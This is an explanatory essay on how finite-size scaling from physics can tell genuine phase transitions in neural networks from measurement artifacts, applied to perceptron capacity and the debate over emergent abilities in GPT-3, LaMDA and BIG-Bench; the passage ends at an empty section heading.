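# Telling real phase transitions inside neural networks from measurement artifacts

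## What a phase transition is and how a finite system is tested for one

A phase transition is a change in a large system from one kind of behaviour to another at a sharp threshold. Water freezes at 0 °C, for example, and iron stops being a magnet above about 770 °C. AI researchers have recently borrowed the term for neural networks, which are programs that learn a task from examples by adjusting many internal numbers called weights. They report that an ability, or the mechanism inside the network that supports it, appears suddenly at some point in training, or once the amount of data or the size of the model passes some threshold. Physicists have a method for testing whether such a jump is a phase transition. They needed one because their computers could simulate only small samples of the magnets and fluids they studied.

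In an invented example, a team trains a small network to add two-digit numbers and saves a copy of it, called a checkpoint, every thousand steps. The checkpoint at step 10,000 gets 4% of the sums right, and the one at step 11,000 gets 95%. In the later checkpoint, the team finds a circuit, a small part of the network that carries out the addition. It consists of a few attention heads (components that move information from one input position to another) and the connections between them. The circuit is barely present at step 10,000, and the team announces a phase transition.

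The change may be a phase transition, or the network may have improved steeply but smoothly through those thousand steps, with no checkpoint in between to show it. The scoring may also have given no credit for a sum with one wrong digit, so that slow progress counted as failure until the very end. The team also trained only one network. A number called the seed fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. With another seed, the change might have been slower or later, or might not have happened at all.

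### Jumps, kinks and steep slopes

Physicists usually explain phase transitions with a toy magnet, the Ising model. Each site of a grid holds a "spin" that points up (+1) or down (−1), and neighbouring spins have lower energy when they agree. The temperature is the control parameter, the quantity the experimenter varies. The average spin is the order parameter, a number that is near zero on one side of the transition and well away from zero on the other. The number of spins is the system size.

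*More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories* (Kadanoff, 2009) uses this magnet to distinguish two kinds of transition. At a low temperature, sweeping an outside magnetic field from "down" to "up" makes the average spin jump from a negative value to a positive one. A transition with a jump like this is called first-order. When the sweep is repeated at higher temperatures, the jump shrinks, reaching zero at a critical temperature. If the field is instead switched off and the magnet is cooled through that temperature, the average spin grows from zero without jumping. This is a continuous, or second-order, transition. The growth starts at a sharply defined point, which appears as a kink in the graph of average spin against temperature.

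In a crossover, the order parameter goes from low to high, perhaps very steeply, but the curve stays smooth however large the system becomes.

The phrase "however large the system becomes" matters because every finite system has a smooth curve. In equilibrium, a configuration with energy H occurs with probability proportional to exp(−H/T), where T is the temperature. Adding these terms over all configurations gives the partition function Z, and the equilibrium averages follow from its logarithm. A magnet with N spins has 2^N configurations, so Z is a finite sum of positive terms that vary smoothly with T, and its logarithm is smooth too. A jump or a kink can appear only when N is infinite. Physicists took time to accept this. Kadanoff repeats a story about a 1937 meeting where the audience could not agree whether the partition function could explain a sharp transition, and the chairman, Hendrik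 Kramers, put the question to a vote.

A smooth curve can approach a jump as a system grows. For example, a single spin in a field h (measured in units of temperature) has average value tanh(h), which rises smoothly from −0.76 to +0.76 as h goes from −1 to +1. If the temperature is so low that N spins lock together and flip as a block, the average becomes tanh(Nh). With 1,000 spins, the same rise happens between h = −0.001 and h = +0.001, which would look like a jump to an observer. The curve is still smooth for every finite N and becomes a step only in the limit of infinite N.

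Strictly speaking, no phase transition ever happens in a finite object. Kadanoff accepts this and treats the concept as an extrapolation from the behaviour of large bodies. Iron has so many atoms that the extrapolation introduces no meaningful error. Neural networks are much smaller, they are not in thermal equilibrium, and nobody writes down a partition function for an ordinary training run. But in both cases, a steep curve from a system of one size is compatible with a first-order transition, a continuous one or a crossover. Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) complain in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* that machine-learning studies commonly declare a transition after fitting an S-shaped curve to one training run, which by the standards of physics is necessary but far from sufficient evidence.

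### A transition with numbers in it

The random graph is one of the simplest systems with a threshold. It has N nodes, and each pair is linked independently with probability p. The control parameter is the average degree, c = (N − 1)p, which is the average number of links per node. The order parameter, S, is the fraction of all nodes that belong to the largest connected cluster. Newman explains in *Random graphs as models of networks* that the graph consists of small clusters when c is low, and that when c exceeds 1, a single "giant" cluster holds a fixed fraction of the nodes, however many there are.

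*The structure and function of complex networks* contains the short derivation. Let u be the chance that a randomly chosen node lies outside the giant cluster. A node is outside only if all its neighbours are outside, which for a node with k neighbours has probability u^k. In a large graph the number of neighbours follows a Poisson distribution with mean c, and averaging u^k over that distribution gives exp(−c(1 − u)). Since S = 1 − u,

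S = 1 − exp(−cS).

S = 0 always solves this equation. For small S, the right-hand side is roughly cS − c²S²/2, so a positive solution exists only if c is greater than 1, and just above that threshold it is S ≈ 2(c − 1). Solving numerically gives S = 0 for every c up to 1, then about 0.02 at c = 1.01, 0.18 at c = 1.1, 0.58 at c = 1.5 and 0.80 at c = 2. The transition is continuous because the slope of S changes from 0 to 2 at c = 1 but S itself does not jump.

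That curve describes an infinite graph. In a finite one, the probability of any particular graph is a product of factors p and (1 − p), so the average of S is a polynomial in p, and polynomials have no kinks. A finite graph instead has a blurred region, or window, around c = 1. Nachmias and Peres, in *Component sizes of the random graph outside the scaling window*, give its width as N^(−1/3), up to a constant factor. N^(−1/3) is 0.1 for N = 1,000 and 0.01 for N = 1,000,000. The largest cluster has a size of order log N well below the window, of order N^(2/3) inside it, and proportional to N well above it. Inside the window, the size also varies from one graph to the next, even when N is huge. We would therefore learn rather little from a single graph drawn at c = 1, and the same is true of a single seed.

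The exponent 1/3 follows from a calculation in *Statistical mechanics methods and phase transitions in optimization problems*. Exactly at the threshold, the probability of a cluster containing a share s of the N nodes falls off as exp(−Ns³/6). This is negligible when Ns³ is much larger than one, so the largest clusters have a share of order N^(−1/3), which is very roughly 100 nodes out of a thousand, or 10,000 out of a million.

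Now compare a quantity that follows a logistic curve,

m = 1 / (1 + exp(−(x − 1)/0.1)),

for every N. It rises from 0.12 at x = 0.8 to 0.88 at x = 1.2, and its width is 0.1 whatever the size of the system. At N = 1,000 the random graph is blurred over about the same range. Given noisy data at that one size, a researcher would have a hard time telling which curve comes from a system with a phase transition. At N = 1,000,000 it is easy, because the random graph's window has shrunk tenfold and the logistic curve has not moved. Note that steepness on its own doesn't help. A logistic curve of width 0.001 is steeper than the random graph with a million nodes, and it is still a crossover.

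### The scaling form

Finite-size scaling turns this comparison into a general method. Near a continuous transition at x_c, the order parameter m of a system of size N should obey

m = N^(−β/ν) F[(x − x_c) N^(1/ν)],

where F is a single function shared by all sizes, and β and ν are constants called critical exponents. The exponent ν fixes how fast the window narrows, since the blurred region has a width of order N^(−1/ν). The factor N^(−β/ν) is how fast the order parameter shrinks at the threshold itself. (Physicists usually write the formula with the length L of one side of the sample. Canossa (2026), in *Subsystem Symmetries and Fracton Models in Quantum Error Correction*, does so. In D dimensions N is L^D, so the value of ν in terms of N is D times larger. Neural networks rarely have a side to measure, and N is the natural choice.)

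For the random graph, both β/ν and 1/ν equal 1/3, so ν = 3 and β = 1. These exponents are consistent with the infinite curve. A little above the window, F(y) has to behave like 2y, so N cancels and S = N^(−1/3) × 2(c − 1)N^(1/3) = 2(c − 1).

To use the formula, a researcher measures m at several sizes, plots m × N^(β/ν) against (x − x_c)N^(1/ν), and looks for values of x_c, β and ν that make all the curves coincide. The logistic quantity fails this test. Its curves already coincide before rescaling, so stretching the axis by a power of N separates them. With three adjustable numbers and noisy data, many sets of curves can appear to coincide, particularly over a narrow range of sizes. Physicists therefore also use other measurements, which depend on the scatter between repeated samples as much as on the average.

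### What the fluctuations add

Measure the order parameter on many copies of the system at the same setting (for a network, many seeds) and write ⟨m⟩ for the average over the copies. The susceptibility is

χ = N(⟨m²⟩ − ⟨m⟩²),

the variance multiplied by the size. Far from a threshold, different parts of a large system fluctuate more or less independently, the variance falls as 1/N and χ settles at a constant. Near a transition the parts move together, and χ has a peak. In the random graph at c = 1, S varies by an amount of order N^(−1/3), so χ is of order N × N^(−2/3) = N^(1/3). That is around 10 for a thousand nodes and around 100 for a million, with no upper limit. At a continuous transition in general the peak grows as N^(γ/ν), with γ a further exponent. At a first-order transition it grows in proportion to N, and its width shrinks as 1/N. At a crossover the peak is there too, but beyond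 some size it stops growing.

The best-known use of this test concerns the early universe. In its first moments, matter was too hot for protons and neutrons to exist, and their constituents, quarks and gluons, moved freely in a plasma. As the universe cooled, the plasma turned into ordinary nuclear matter, and for decades physicists did not know whether this happened through a phase transition. In *The order of the quantum chromodynamics transition*, Aoki, Endrődi and colleagues simulated the change on grids of several volumes, the largest eight times the smallest. A first-order transition would have made the susceptibility peak eight times higher, but they found no dependence on volume. They then removed the effect of the grid spacing and plotted the inverse of the peak height, which must go to zero in an infinite volume if there is a true transition. It went to 22, with an uncertainty of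 2, so the change was a rapid crossover. *Lattice QCD (2014)*, a review, compares this result with a simpler theory that has gluons but no quarks. Both theories have a peak at any single volume, but in the simpler theory the peak grows in proportion to the volume, as it should at a first-order transition.

The test can go wrong if the systems are too small. *Phase diagram of the lattice SU(2) Higgs model (2009)* revisited a particle-physics model at a setting that all earlier studies had classed as first-order. On grids of up to about 18 sites per side, the peaks grew in proportion to the volume, as expected for a first-order transition. On larger grids they stopped doing so, and there turned out to be no transition at that setting. Sites influenced each other over a distance of about 10 grid spacings, so a grid of 18 was hardly bigger than one correlated patch. The sizes tested therefore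 have to extend well past the scale on which the parts of the system act together, and in a neural network no one knows that scale in advance.

A second statistic, the Binder cumulant, locates the threshold without any fitting:

U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / (3⟨m²⟩²).

If m scatters around zero in a bell curve, ⟨m⁴⟩ is exactly 3⟨m²⟩² and U is 0. If m is always close to +1 or −1, ⟨m⁴⟩ and ⟨m²⟩ are both close to 1 and U is close to 2/3. As a magnet cools, U rises from 0 to 2/3, and the rise is steeper for larger magnets. Substituting the scaling form into U cancels the factor N^(−β/ν), which appears to the fourth power in both the numerator and the denominator. U then depends only on (x − x_c)N^(1/ν), which is zero at x = x_c for every N. So at a continuous transition the curves for all sizes pass through nearly the same point. *Diffusion Models for Sampling Near Criticality in Lattice Field Theories (2026)*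 uses these crossings to find a model's threshold, with the susceptibility peak as a check. At a crossover the curves have no common crossing, and Canossa treats the lack of one as a hint of a crossover, though not as proof.

Order parameters for neural networks, such as the strength of a circuit, are often positive by construction, which changes the shape of the U curve. If all seeds agree closely on some small positive value on the low side of the transition, U is near 2/3 on both sides, and the curve dips in the middle instead of climbing. The values 0 and 2/3 then lose their usual meaning. Bi and colleagues point out that the argument for a common crossing doesn't depend on symmetry between plus and minus, though it still requires the scaling form to hold.

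Near the threshold of a first-order transition, two states compete, and a finite system spends part of its time in each, so a histogram of its measured values has two peaks. Mixed states are rare because forming a boundary between the two phases takes energy, and they get rarer as the system grows, so the valley between the peaks deepens. The competition also produces hysteresis, meaning that the system switches at different points when the control parameter is swept up and then down, as when very pure water stays liquid below 0 °C. The two peaks can make U strongly negative. If a fraction w of the samples has m = 1 and the rest have m near 0, then ⟨m²⟩ and ⟨m⁴⟩ both equal w and U = 1 − 1/(3w), which for w = 0.1 is about −2.3. A deep negative dip in U is therefore a standard sign of a first-order transition.

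The shape of the histogram can also depend on system size. *Scaling Study of the Two-Flavor Chiral Phase Transition* describes a simulation in which the histogram showed signs of two peaks on a grid 8 sites wide but had one clear peak on a grid 16 sites wide. In neural networks, two peaks can also appear without competing phases. If every seed improves smoothly but some start later than others, then at a given training step some runs are good and some are bad, which gives the histogram two peaks.

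### Storage capacity: an early case in neural networks

*Finite size scaling in neural networks* (Nadler and Fink, 1996) applied finite-size scaling to the perceptron, a network with a single layer. A perceptron multiplies each of its N inputs by a weight, adds up the results and outputs the sign of the sum. Its task is to produce a prescribed output for each of p random input patterns. Weights that get every output right nearly always exist when there are few patterns and almost never exist when there are many. The control parameter is α = p/N, the number of patterns per weight, and the measured quantity is P, the fraction of random pattern sets for which such weights exist.

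When the weights may take any value, there is an exact formula:

P = 2^(1−p) × [C(p−1, 0) + C(p−1, 1) + … + C(p−1, N−1)],

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. At p = 2N the bracket contains exactly half of a symmetric row of binomial coefficients, so P is 1/2 for every N. On either side of α = 2 the size makes all the difference:

| Weights N | P at α = 1.8 | P at α = 2 | P at α = 2.2 |
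|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | above 0.9999 | 0.50 | below 0.0001 |

The curves cross at α = 2 and steepen around it. The window narrows as N^(−1/2), so ν = 2, and with that value Nadler and Fink collapsed all the curves onto one. Physicists usually justify finite-size scaling with a correlation length, which a perceptron lacks because it has no spatial distances. The method works here anyway, which is encouraging for its use on other networks.

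P is also a pass-or-fail score, so a weight setting that gets all patterns but one right counts as a failure. AI researchers have debated whether such scores create artificial jumps, and Bi and colleagues argue that test accuracy and training loss can't be order parameters because they don't probe the network's internal representations. That seems too strong as a general rule, because P doesn't probe them either, yet the perceptron's transition is real. P is still safer than most test scores, because it measures whether a solution exists rather than how well a trained network did.

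The harder case in the 1996 paper is the perceptron whose weights can only be +1 or −1. No simple formula exists, so Nadler and Fink tried every setting of the weights by computer, for N up to 30 (about a billion settings). The curves crossed again, and collapsing them gave a capacity of 0.796, with a standard error of 0.010. In 1989, the physicists Krauth and Mézard had calculated 0.833, using a method without rigorous proof. Nadler and Fink concluded that this calculation was probably inadequate.

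It was right. Huang (2024), in *Capacity threshold for the Ising perceptron*, proved that the capacity is at most the Krauth–Mézard value, provided that a certain explicit function never goes above zero. Ding and Sun had already proved the matching lower bound under a similar condition. Shmalo (2026), in *The storage capacity of the Ising perceptron*, verified both conditions with computer-assisted interval arithmetic, and this fixes the capacity at 0.8331. Nadler and Fink's estimate was off by almost four of their own standard errors. Those errors covered the random choice of pattern sets and could not cover whatever still changes between N = 30 and infinity. Their data got the existence of the threshold right and its position slightly wrong, which seems to me-

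rit some caution about any threshold that comes from small systems alone.

Other models converge far more slowly. *Factual recall in linear associative memories (2026)* studies a one-layer memory that stores facts as pairs. The memory's predicted capacity threshold is exactly 1/2 in a suitable unit, but the finite-size error should shrink only as 1/log of the size. Going from a thousand items to a million would therefore only halve the error, while the same increase narrows the random graph's window by a factor of ten.

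### The second variable

Every example so far had one quantity to sweep and another to enlarge: the average degree and the number of nodes, the temperature and the volume, the load α and the number of weights. Claims about neural networks often involve only one. The usual report that an ability is "abrupt with scale" plots a test score against model size. Model size is then the control parameter, and no other quantity serves as N. However many models the plot includes, it is a single curve, like a random graph experiment run only at N = 1,000.

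Four quantities could fill the two roles, and reports of sudden change tend to run them together.

Training time is the easiest control parameter to sweep, since one run with frequent checkpoints gives a whole curve. But unlike temperature, training time can't be reversed, so there is no direct test for hysteresis.

The amount of training data is a better control parameter. A researcher can train separate networks to completion on 30%, 40% and 50% of the possible examples. They can also test for hysteresis by training a network on plenty of data and then continuing its training on less.

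Model size could serve as the control parameter or as the system size in finite-size scaling. Bi and colleagues object to the second use. They argue that changing the width, depth or parameter count gives a different class of model, whereas finite-size scaling requires a larger version of the same system. The objection has force for large language models, whose makers often change the data and training recipe along with the size. But it can't rule out the method for all neural networks, because finite-size scaling works very well for the perceptron, where N is the number of weights. In that case, though, Nadler and Fink enlarged the task along with the model, keeping the number of patterns per weight fixed while they compared sizes.

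Finally, task size is how much there is to learn, such as the number of facts to store or the range of numbers to add. Bi and colleagues study networks that memorize modular addition first and generalize much later ("grokking"), and they increase the task size while keeping the network fixed. They concede that if the task grew large enough, the network's capacity would become the bottleneck and the experiment would measure something else.

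The two variables also have to be combined correctly. If the perceptron's success is plotted against the raw number of patterns p, the threshold is at 20 for N = 10 and at 2,000 for N = 1,000. The curves never cross at a common point, and the window, measured in patterns, widens as N^(1/2). The transition is obvious when success is plotted against p/N instead. Similarly, the random graph's threshold stays fixed in c but moves towards zero in the edge probability p. For a claim about model size, the corresponding quantity might be parameters per fact, or parameters per some power of the task size, and for most abilities of language models nobody knows which. A researcher who picks the wrong one could miss a real transition, or see curves steepen only because the scale of the axis changes with size.

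## Arithmetic in GPT-3: when the scoring rule makes the jump

OpenAI trained eight language models, ranging from 125 million parameters (weights) to GPT-3's 175 billion. A language model writes text one token at a time, and a token can be a word, part of a word or a few digits. To test arithmetic, the researchers gave each model 2,000 random problems of each kind, showed it some worked examples before each problem, and gave credit only if the whole answer was right. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reports that the largest model got 80.2% of three-digit additions right and about 25% of four-digit ones. The second largest, with 13 billion parameters, got less than 10% on both.

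Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, used curves like this one to define an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it, larger models have it, and extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. On a graph of score against scale, performance stays near random up to some critical size and then rises well above random. Wei and colleagues called this a phase transition. One of their examples was an arithmetic test that mixed three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then jumped at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models jumped at 68 billion.

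These curves have no second quantity to serve as the system size. They also have only one training run per model size, and the model sizes are unevenly spaced. Up to 13 billion parameters, each GPT-3 model is at most three times as large as the one before. The next model is 13 times as large, and most of the improvement in three-digit addition happens at that step.

### From a smooth loss to a steep score

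Wei and colleagues warned that exact matching could make gradual progress look like emergence. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) calculated how this could happen.

It starts from the loss, the quantity that training pushes down. For a single token, the loss is ℓ = −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct token. Researchers have found that a language model's average loss falls smoothly with size, roughly as a power law. Let M be the number of parameters, and let a and c be positive constants. Then

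ℓ(M) = (M/c)^(−a),

and the probability of getting one token right is

p(M) = exp(−ℓ(M)).

Now suppose the answer has L tokens and the scoring rule requires all of them to be correct. If errors on different tokens are independent, the accuracy is

A(M) = p(M)^L = exp(−L (M/c)^(−a)).

Schaeffer and colleagues concede that the independence assumption is false and use the power law only as an illustration. Their argument depends only on the per-token probability rising smoothly.

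An alternative score is the token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the answer. If the model at least gets the length right, its expected value is L(1 − p), which is a straight line in p. For five-token answers the two scores compare as follows:

| Per-token probability p | Loss per token | Exact-match accuracy | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
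| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.08 | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.5 |

The average number of wrong tokens falls by 0.5 from each row to the next, but the first step adds 5 percentage points of accuracy and the last adds 26. A researcher who tested only the models in the first and last rows would see accuracy rise from 3% to 59%.

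A multiple-choice test distorts progress in another way, by giving full credit if the model assigns the correct option the highest probability and none otherwise. With two options, raising the correct one's probability from 49% to 51% changes the score on that question from 0 to 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general mechanism using a continuous hidden score Z and a threshold τ, where the benchmark measures only the probability that Z exceeds τ.

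The size of the test matters too. A model with p = 0.2, twice as good as guessing digits at random, gets five in a row right 0.03% of the time. On a test of 2,000 problems, it would average fewer than one correct answer, so it will often score exactly zero and seem to have no ability.

Published GPT-3 scores allow a rough check of the formula, which predicts that −log A falls as M^(−a). The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) cites three-digit addition scores of 1%, 8% and 80% for the models with about 6.7, 13 and 175 billion parameters. The corresponding values of −log A are 4.6, 2.5 and 0.22. The first increase in model size implies a = 0.91 and the second a = 0.93, whatever the answer length L, so a single smooth curve would produce all three scores. The test is weak because the formula has two adjustable constants and there are only three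 points, one of them heavily rounded. Also, an exponent of 0.9 means that the loss on these sums fell almost in inverse proportion to model size, far faster than a language model's average loss on ordinary text falls. The formula explains how a smooth per-token improvement produces a steep rise in the score, but not why the improvement on sums was so fast.

### Rescoring GPT-3

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on the four sizes of GPT-3 that OpenAI then offered through its public interface: 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. They gave each model two worked examples and then asked it to multiply a pair of two-digit numbers or add a pair of four-digit numbers.

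With exact-match scoring, the familiar jump appeared for answers of four or five digits. Scoring the same outputs by token edit distance produced curves that improved gradually with model size. Because the outputs were identical, the difference comes entirely from the scoring rule. As predicted, accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, and edit distance grew roughly in proportion to length.

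They also kept the exact-match rule and generated more test problems. On the larger test, every model scored above chance, including the small ones that had seemed unable to do the task.

I find the rescoring persuasive evidence that the small models had some ability. It is weaker evidence that ability improves smoothly with size, because four points cannot distinguish a smooth curve from one with a kink, and the last two models differ in size by a factor of 26.

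Berti and colleagues also argue that edit distance measures resemblance between strings more than skill at arithmetic. In their example, a model that answers 2724 to 4237 + 5487 is one edit away from the correct answer, 9724, but off by 7,000. I think the example is weaker than it looks, since a model that gets the last three digits right has done most of the column addition. Edit distance does have a related flaw, though, because a model that merely learns to reply with a number of the right length will improve its edit distance without learning to add.

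Berti and colleagues' complaint about the graphs is fairer. The plot of accuracy on the larger test has a logarithmic vertical axis, so a rise from 10% to nearly 100% takes up no more room than a rise from 0.1% to 1%. They ask whether the larger rise isn't a significant jump. They add that Schaeffer and colleagues claim only a "qualitative" match between their formula and the data, with no error bounds or statistical test. Neither side disputes that the large model is much better at arithmetic, but they disagree about whether the improvement was sudden and unpredictable. A logarithmic axis is a reasonable way to look for a predictable trend, as long as readers don't mistake the gentle slope for a small gain.

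### Counting jumps in BIG-Bench

If scoring rules make the jumps, then jumps should cluster under particular rules. Schaeffer and colleagues looked for this in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 test tasks on which several companies had published results. They used an existing measure called the emergence score. For models in order of size with results y₁, y₂, …, it is

E = sign(argmax y − argmin y) × (max y − min y) / √median[(y_i − y_(i−1))²].

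The sign is positive if the best result comes from a larger model than the worst result. The rest of the formula divides the total range of scores by the typical change in score from one model to the next, so E is high when a few steps account for most of the improvement.

Of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics, at most 5 showed possible emergence by this measure. In a list of emergent abilities that Wei had compiled by hand, the cases fell under only 4 of the 39. Exact string match and multiple-choice grade accounted for more than 92% of the cases on the list.

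The 92% is hard to interpret without a base rate. If most tasks in BIG-Bench use one of those two metrics, most emergent abilities would appear under them even if the choice of metric had no effect. Schaeffer and colleagues partly answer this by noting that many tasks have several metrics and that the other metrics mostly show no emergence.

Berti and colleagues object to the emergence score itself. They take the cutoff for calling a case emergent to be 100, and argue that a score between 20 and 100 might also qualify. In their example, four models score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, so the steps between them are 5, 10 and 70. The median squared step is 100. Dividing the total gain of 85 by the square root of that median gives E = 85/10 = 8.5, despite the obvious jump at the end.

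The emergence score also depends on how many small models the researchers happened to test, not only on how sharp the jump is. Suppose we test three more models between the first and second in the example, and they get 6%, 7% and 8%. The last step is still from 20% to 90%, but the typical step is now much smaller, so E rises to 54. Any count of emergent cases based on this score also depends on how many small models were tested, whatever the cutoff.

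BIG-Bench had stored the outputs for one model family, LaMDA, so Schaeffer and colleagues could rescore them. On tasks with a jump in multiple-choice grade, the jumps disappeared when they switched to the Brier score. The Brier score adds up, over all the options, the squared difference between the probability the model gave an option and the truth (1 for the correct option and 0 for the rest), so lower is better.

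### Making jumps in vision models

In the remaining test, Schaeffer and colleagues chose metrics to try to create sudden abilities in image models, where researchers had not reported any.

They trained small autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it, on a standard set of photographs. The average reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when they instead measured the fraction of test images with an error below a fixed cutoff, the score jumped for some cutoffs. In another experiment, transformers (the type of network behind language models) classified sequences of handwritten characters. Accuracy on single characters rose gradually with network size, but the ability seemed to appear suddenly when only sequences without mistakes counted as correct. A third family of networks, which classified handwritten digits, behaved the same way.

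A scoring rule alone can produce a curve that looks just like a published emergent ability, but this doesn't establish that it produced any particular published result. Schaeffer and colleagues say that language models may have real emergent abilities, and claim only that some of the reported ones appear to be artifacts of the analysis.

### A threshold that survives the change of metric

Wei and colleagues had already looked at smoother measures. For six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that LaMDA's loss on the correct answer improved with size even where accuracy was flat, as Schaeffer and colleagues later argued. On the three tasks where the model had to write out an answer, however, the loss curve had an "elbow" at the point where accuracy began to rise sharply. Metrics that give partial credit also jumped on several tasks. This last finding is weaker evidence, because Schaeffer and colleagues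 showed in simulations that two of those metrics, BLEU and ROUGE, drop sharply with a small increase in the rate of token errors.

The most substantial reply comes from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 language models of 300 million to 32 billion parameters from scratch on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They plotted test results against each model's pre-training loss (its average loss on the training text) instead of its size.

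Two models with the same loss did about equally well, even if one was much smaller and had trained for longer. On eight of the twelve benchmarks, results improved steadily from the start. The other four were MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects), its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of a set of school mathematics problems. On these four, every model stayed at the level of random guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved gradually.

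Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. The probability of the correct option stayed flat until the same threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, but Du and colleagues explain that this shouldn't count as support for Schaeffer and colleagues, because a model can lower, and so improve, its Brier score just by becoming less confident. A model that answers every four-option question with "A" at 100% confidence scores 0 on the quarter it gets right and 2 on the rest, for an average of 1.5. A model that gives each option 25% every time averages half that, 0.75, even though its answers don't depend on the questions either. Only a score below 0.75 is therefore evidence of knowledge.

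They then applied this to the LaMDA graphs, which cover four tasks with 2, 2, 4 and 5 options. If Schaeffer and colleagues divided the Brier score by the number of options, as the low values suggest, then random guessing scores 0.25, 0.25, 0.1875 and 0.16, and only the largest model does better than that. On that reading, the smooth curves mostly reflect small models becoming less overconfident, and the ability still appears only at the largest size. The division is a guess, but the general point about the baseline doesn't depend on it.

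Loss on the correct answer can also mislead, by making a sudden change look gradual. Wei and colleagues found that on their three multiple-choice tasks, the loss fell for correct and incorrect options together, and the two separated only at the scale where accuracy rose. Below that scale, the models were getting better at something other than telling right answers from wrong ones. The safest choice is a continuous measure that compares the right answer with the wrong ones and has a known value for guessing.

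In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues followed individual questions through each step of scoring, for five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. On one set of science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer tracked training compute closely (a correlation above 0.75) for about 90% of questions. When they compared that answer with the specific wrong options, the share fell to 40%. It was almost the same with the Brier score and lower still with accuracy. Predicting a multiple-choice result therefore also requires predicting how probability moves among the wrong answers. On these tests, a curve can be smooth and continuous without being predictable, although the 2023 paper described curves that were "smooth, continuous, predictable".

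Du and colleagues describe performance, after subtracting the guessing level, as zero above the threshold at 2.2 and rising steadily below it. If this is a phase transition, the gradual rise suggests a continuous one, with a kink at the threshold rather than a jump. But a kink is hard to tell from a smooth bend when the saved checkpoints are 43 billion tokens apart. The only candidate for a system size is the number of parameters, and the curves for 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters coincide without any rescaling. A crossover produces curves like these, which don't steepen as the system grows. Results from the smaller models don't settle the question, because none of them got much past the guessing level on these four benchmarks. I'd conclude that the flat stretch is real, but that how sharply it ends is unknown.

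### Newer evidence

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have not settled whether such jumps are real or come from the scoring rule. According to Berti and colleagues, Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and measured how many of the facts a model learned. They reported sharp transitions both as the model grew and as the share of biographies rose, and the transitions also appeared in the validation loss, a continuous measure. Other researchers trained models with hundreds of different random seeds and found that the distribution of results had two peaks under continuous metrics.

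By contrast, Berti and colleagues report that Sun and Wang (2025) found no sharp transition with model size in public leaderboard results for 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones. But a leaderboard mixes models with different designs and training data. If each model family had its own abrupt threshold, as GPT-3 and LaMDA seemed to in arithmetic, pooling their results would make the overall trend look gradual.

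The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not others, since researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous metrics, in the loss on individual examples and inside networks during single training runs. That seems right to me, and it justifies the advice in *From Approximation to Emergence* that before claiming emergence, researchers should try a continuous score, separate the questions by difficulty, vary the prompts, remove the worked examples and look for internal quantities that change before the visible jump.

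### Steepness without a singularity

Even where the scoring rule explains everything, it produces only a crossover. This can be read off the formula for accuracy, which is equivalent to

A = exp(−(M/M_L)^(−a)), with M_L = c × L^(1/a).

On a logarithmic size axis, a longer answer shifts the curve to the right without changing its shape. With a = 0.9, reaching the same accuracy on a five-token answer requires a model about six times as large as on a one-token answer. For both lengths, raising accuracy from 10% to 90% takes a 31-fold increase in size.

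In this argument, the closest analogue of system size is the answer length L. At a phase transition, the window would narrow relative to the threshold as L grew, but here it stays a factor of 31 wide. In the limit of infinitely long answers, every model of finite size has zero accuracy, so no threshold remains where accuracy could jump or kink. But all-or-nothing scoring alone is not enough reason to dismiss a transition, because the perceptron's pass-or-fail curves did steepen around a fixed load.

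A multiple-choice grade on a single question can jump abruptly at the model size where the correct option first ranks above the others. A benchmark averages over many questions, and models start answering them correctly at different sizes, so the average rises gradually. The average would jump only if models started answering all the questions correctly at the same size.

The argument starts from a smooth per-token probability and doesn't address what happens inside the network to produce it. That probability could rise smoothly even if a circuit for carrying digits were absent in one model and complete in the next, because it averages over columns that need a carry, columns that don't, and everything else that improves with size. (According to the GPT-3 paper, the model's wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1.) Barez and colleagues point out that a mechanism can also develop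 gradually while the behaviour it supports appears suddenly. They regard it as an open question which jumps in behaviour reflect real changes of mechanism.

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, argue that the debate shouldn't be about benchmark curves at all. In their view, emergence in the sense used in physics and biology requires a simpler, higher-level description of the system that explains its behaviour without reference to every weight. An accuracy curve, abrupt or smooth, can't provide that. For GPT-3 the question will probably stay unresolved, because OpenAI never released the weights, and outside researchers could only send the model sums and score the replies.

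## Length generalization across hundreds of seeds: when a single run makes the jump

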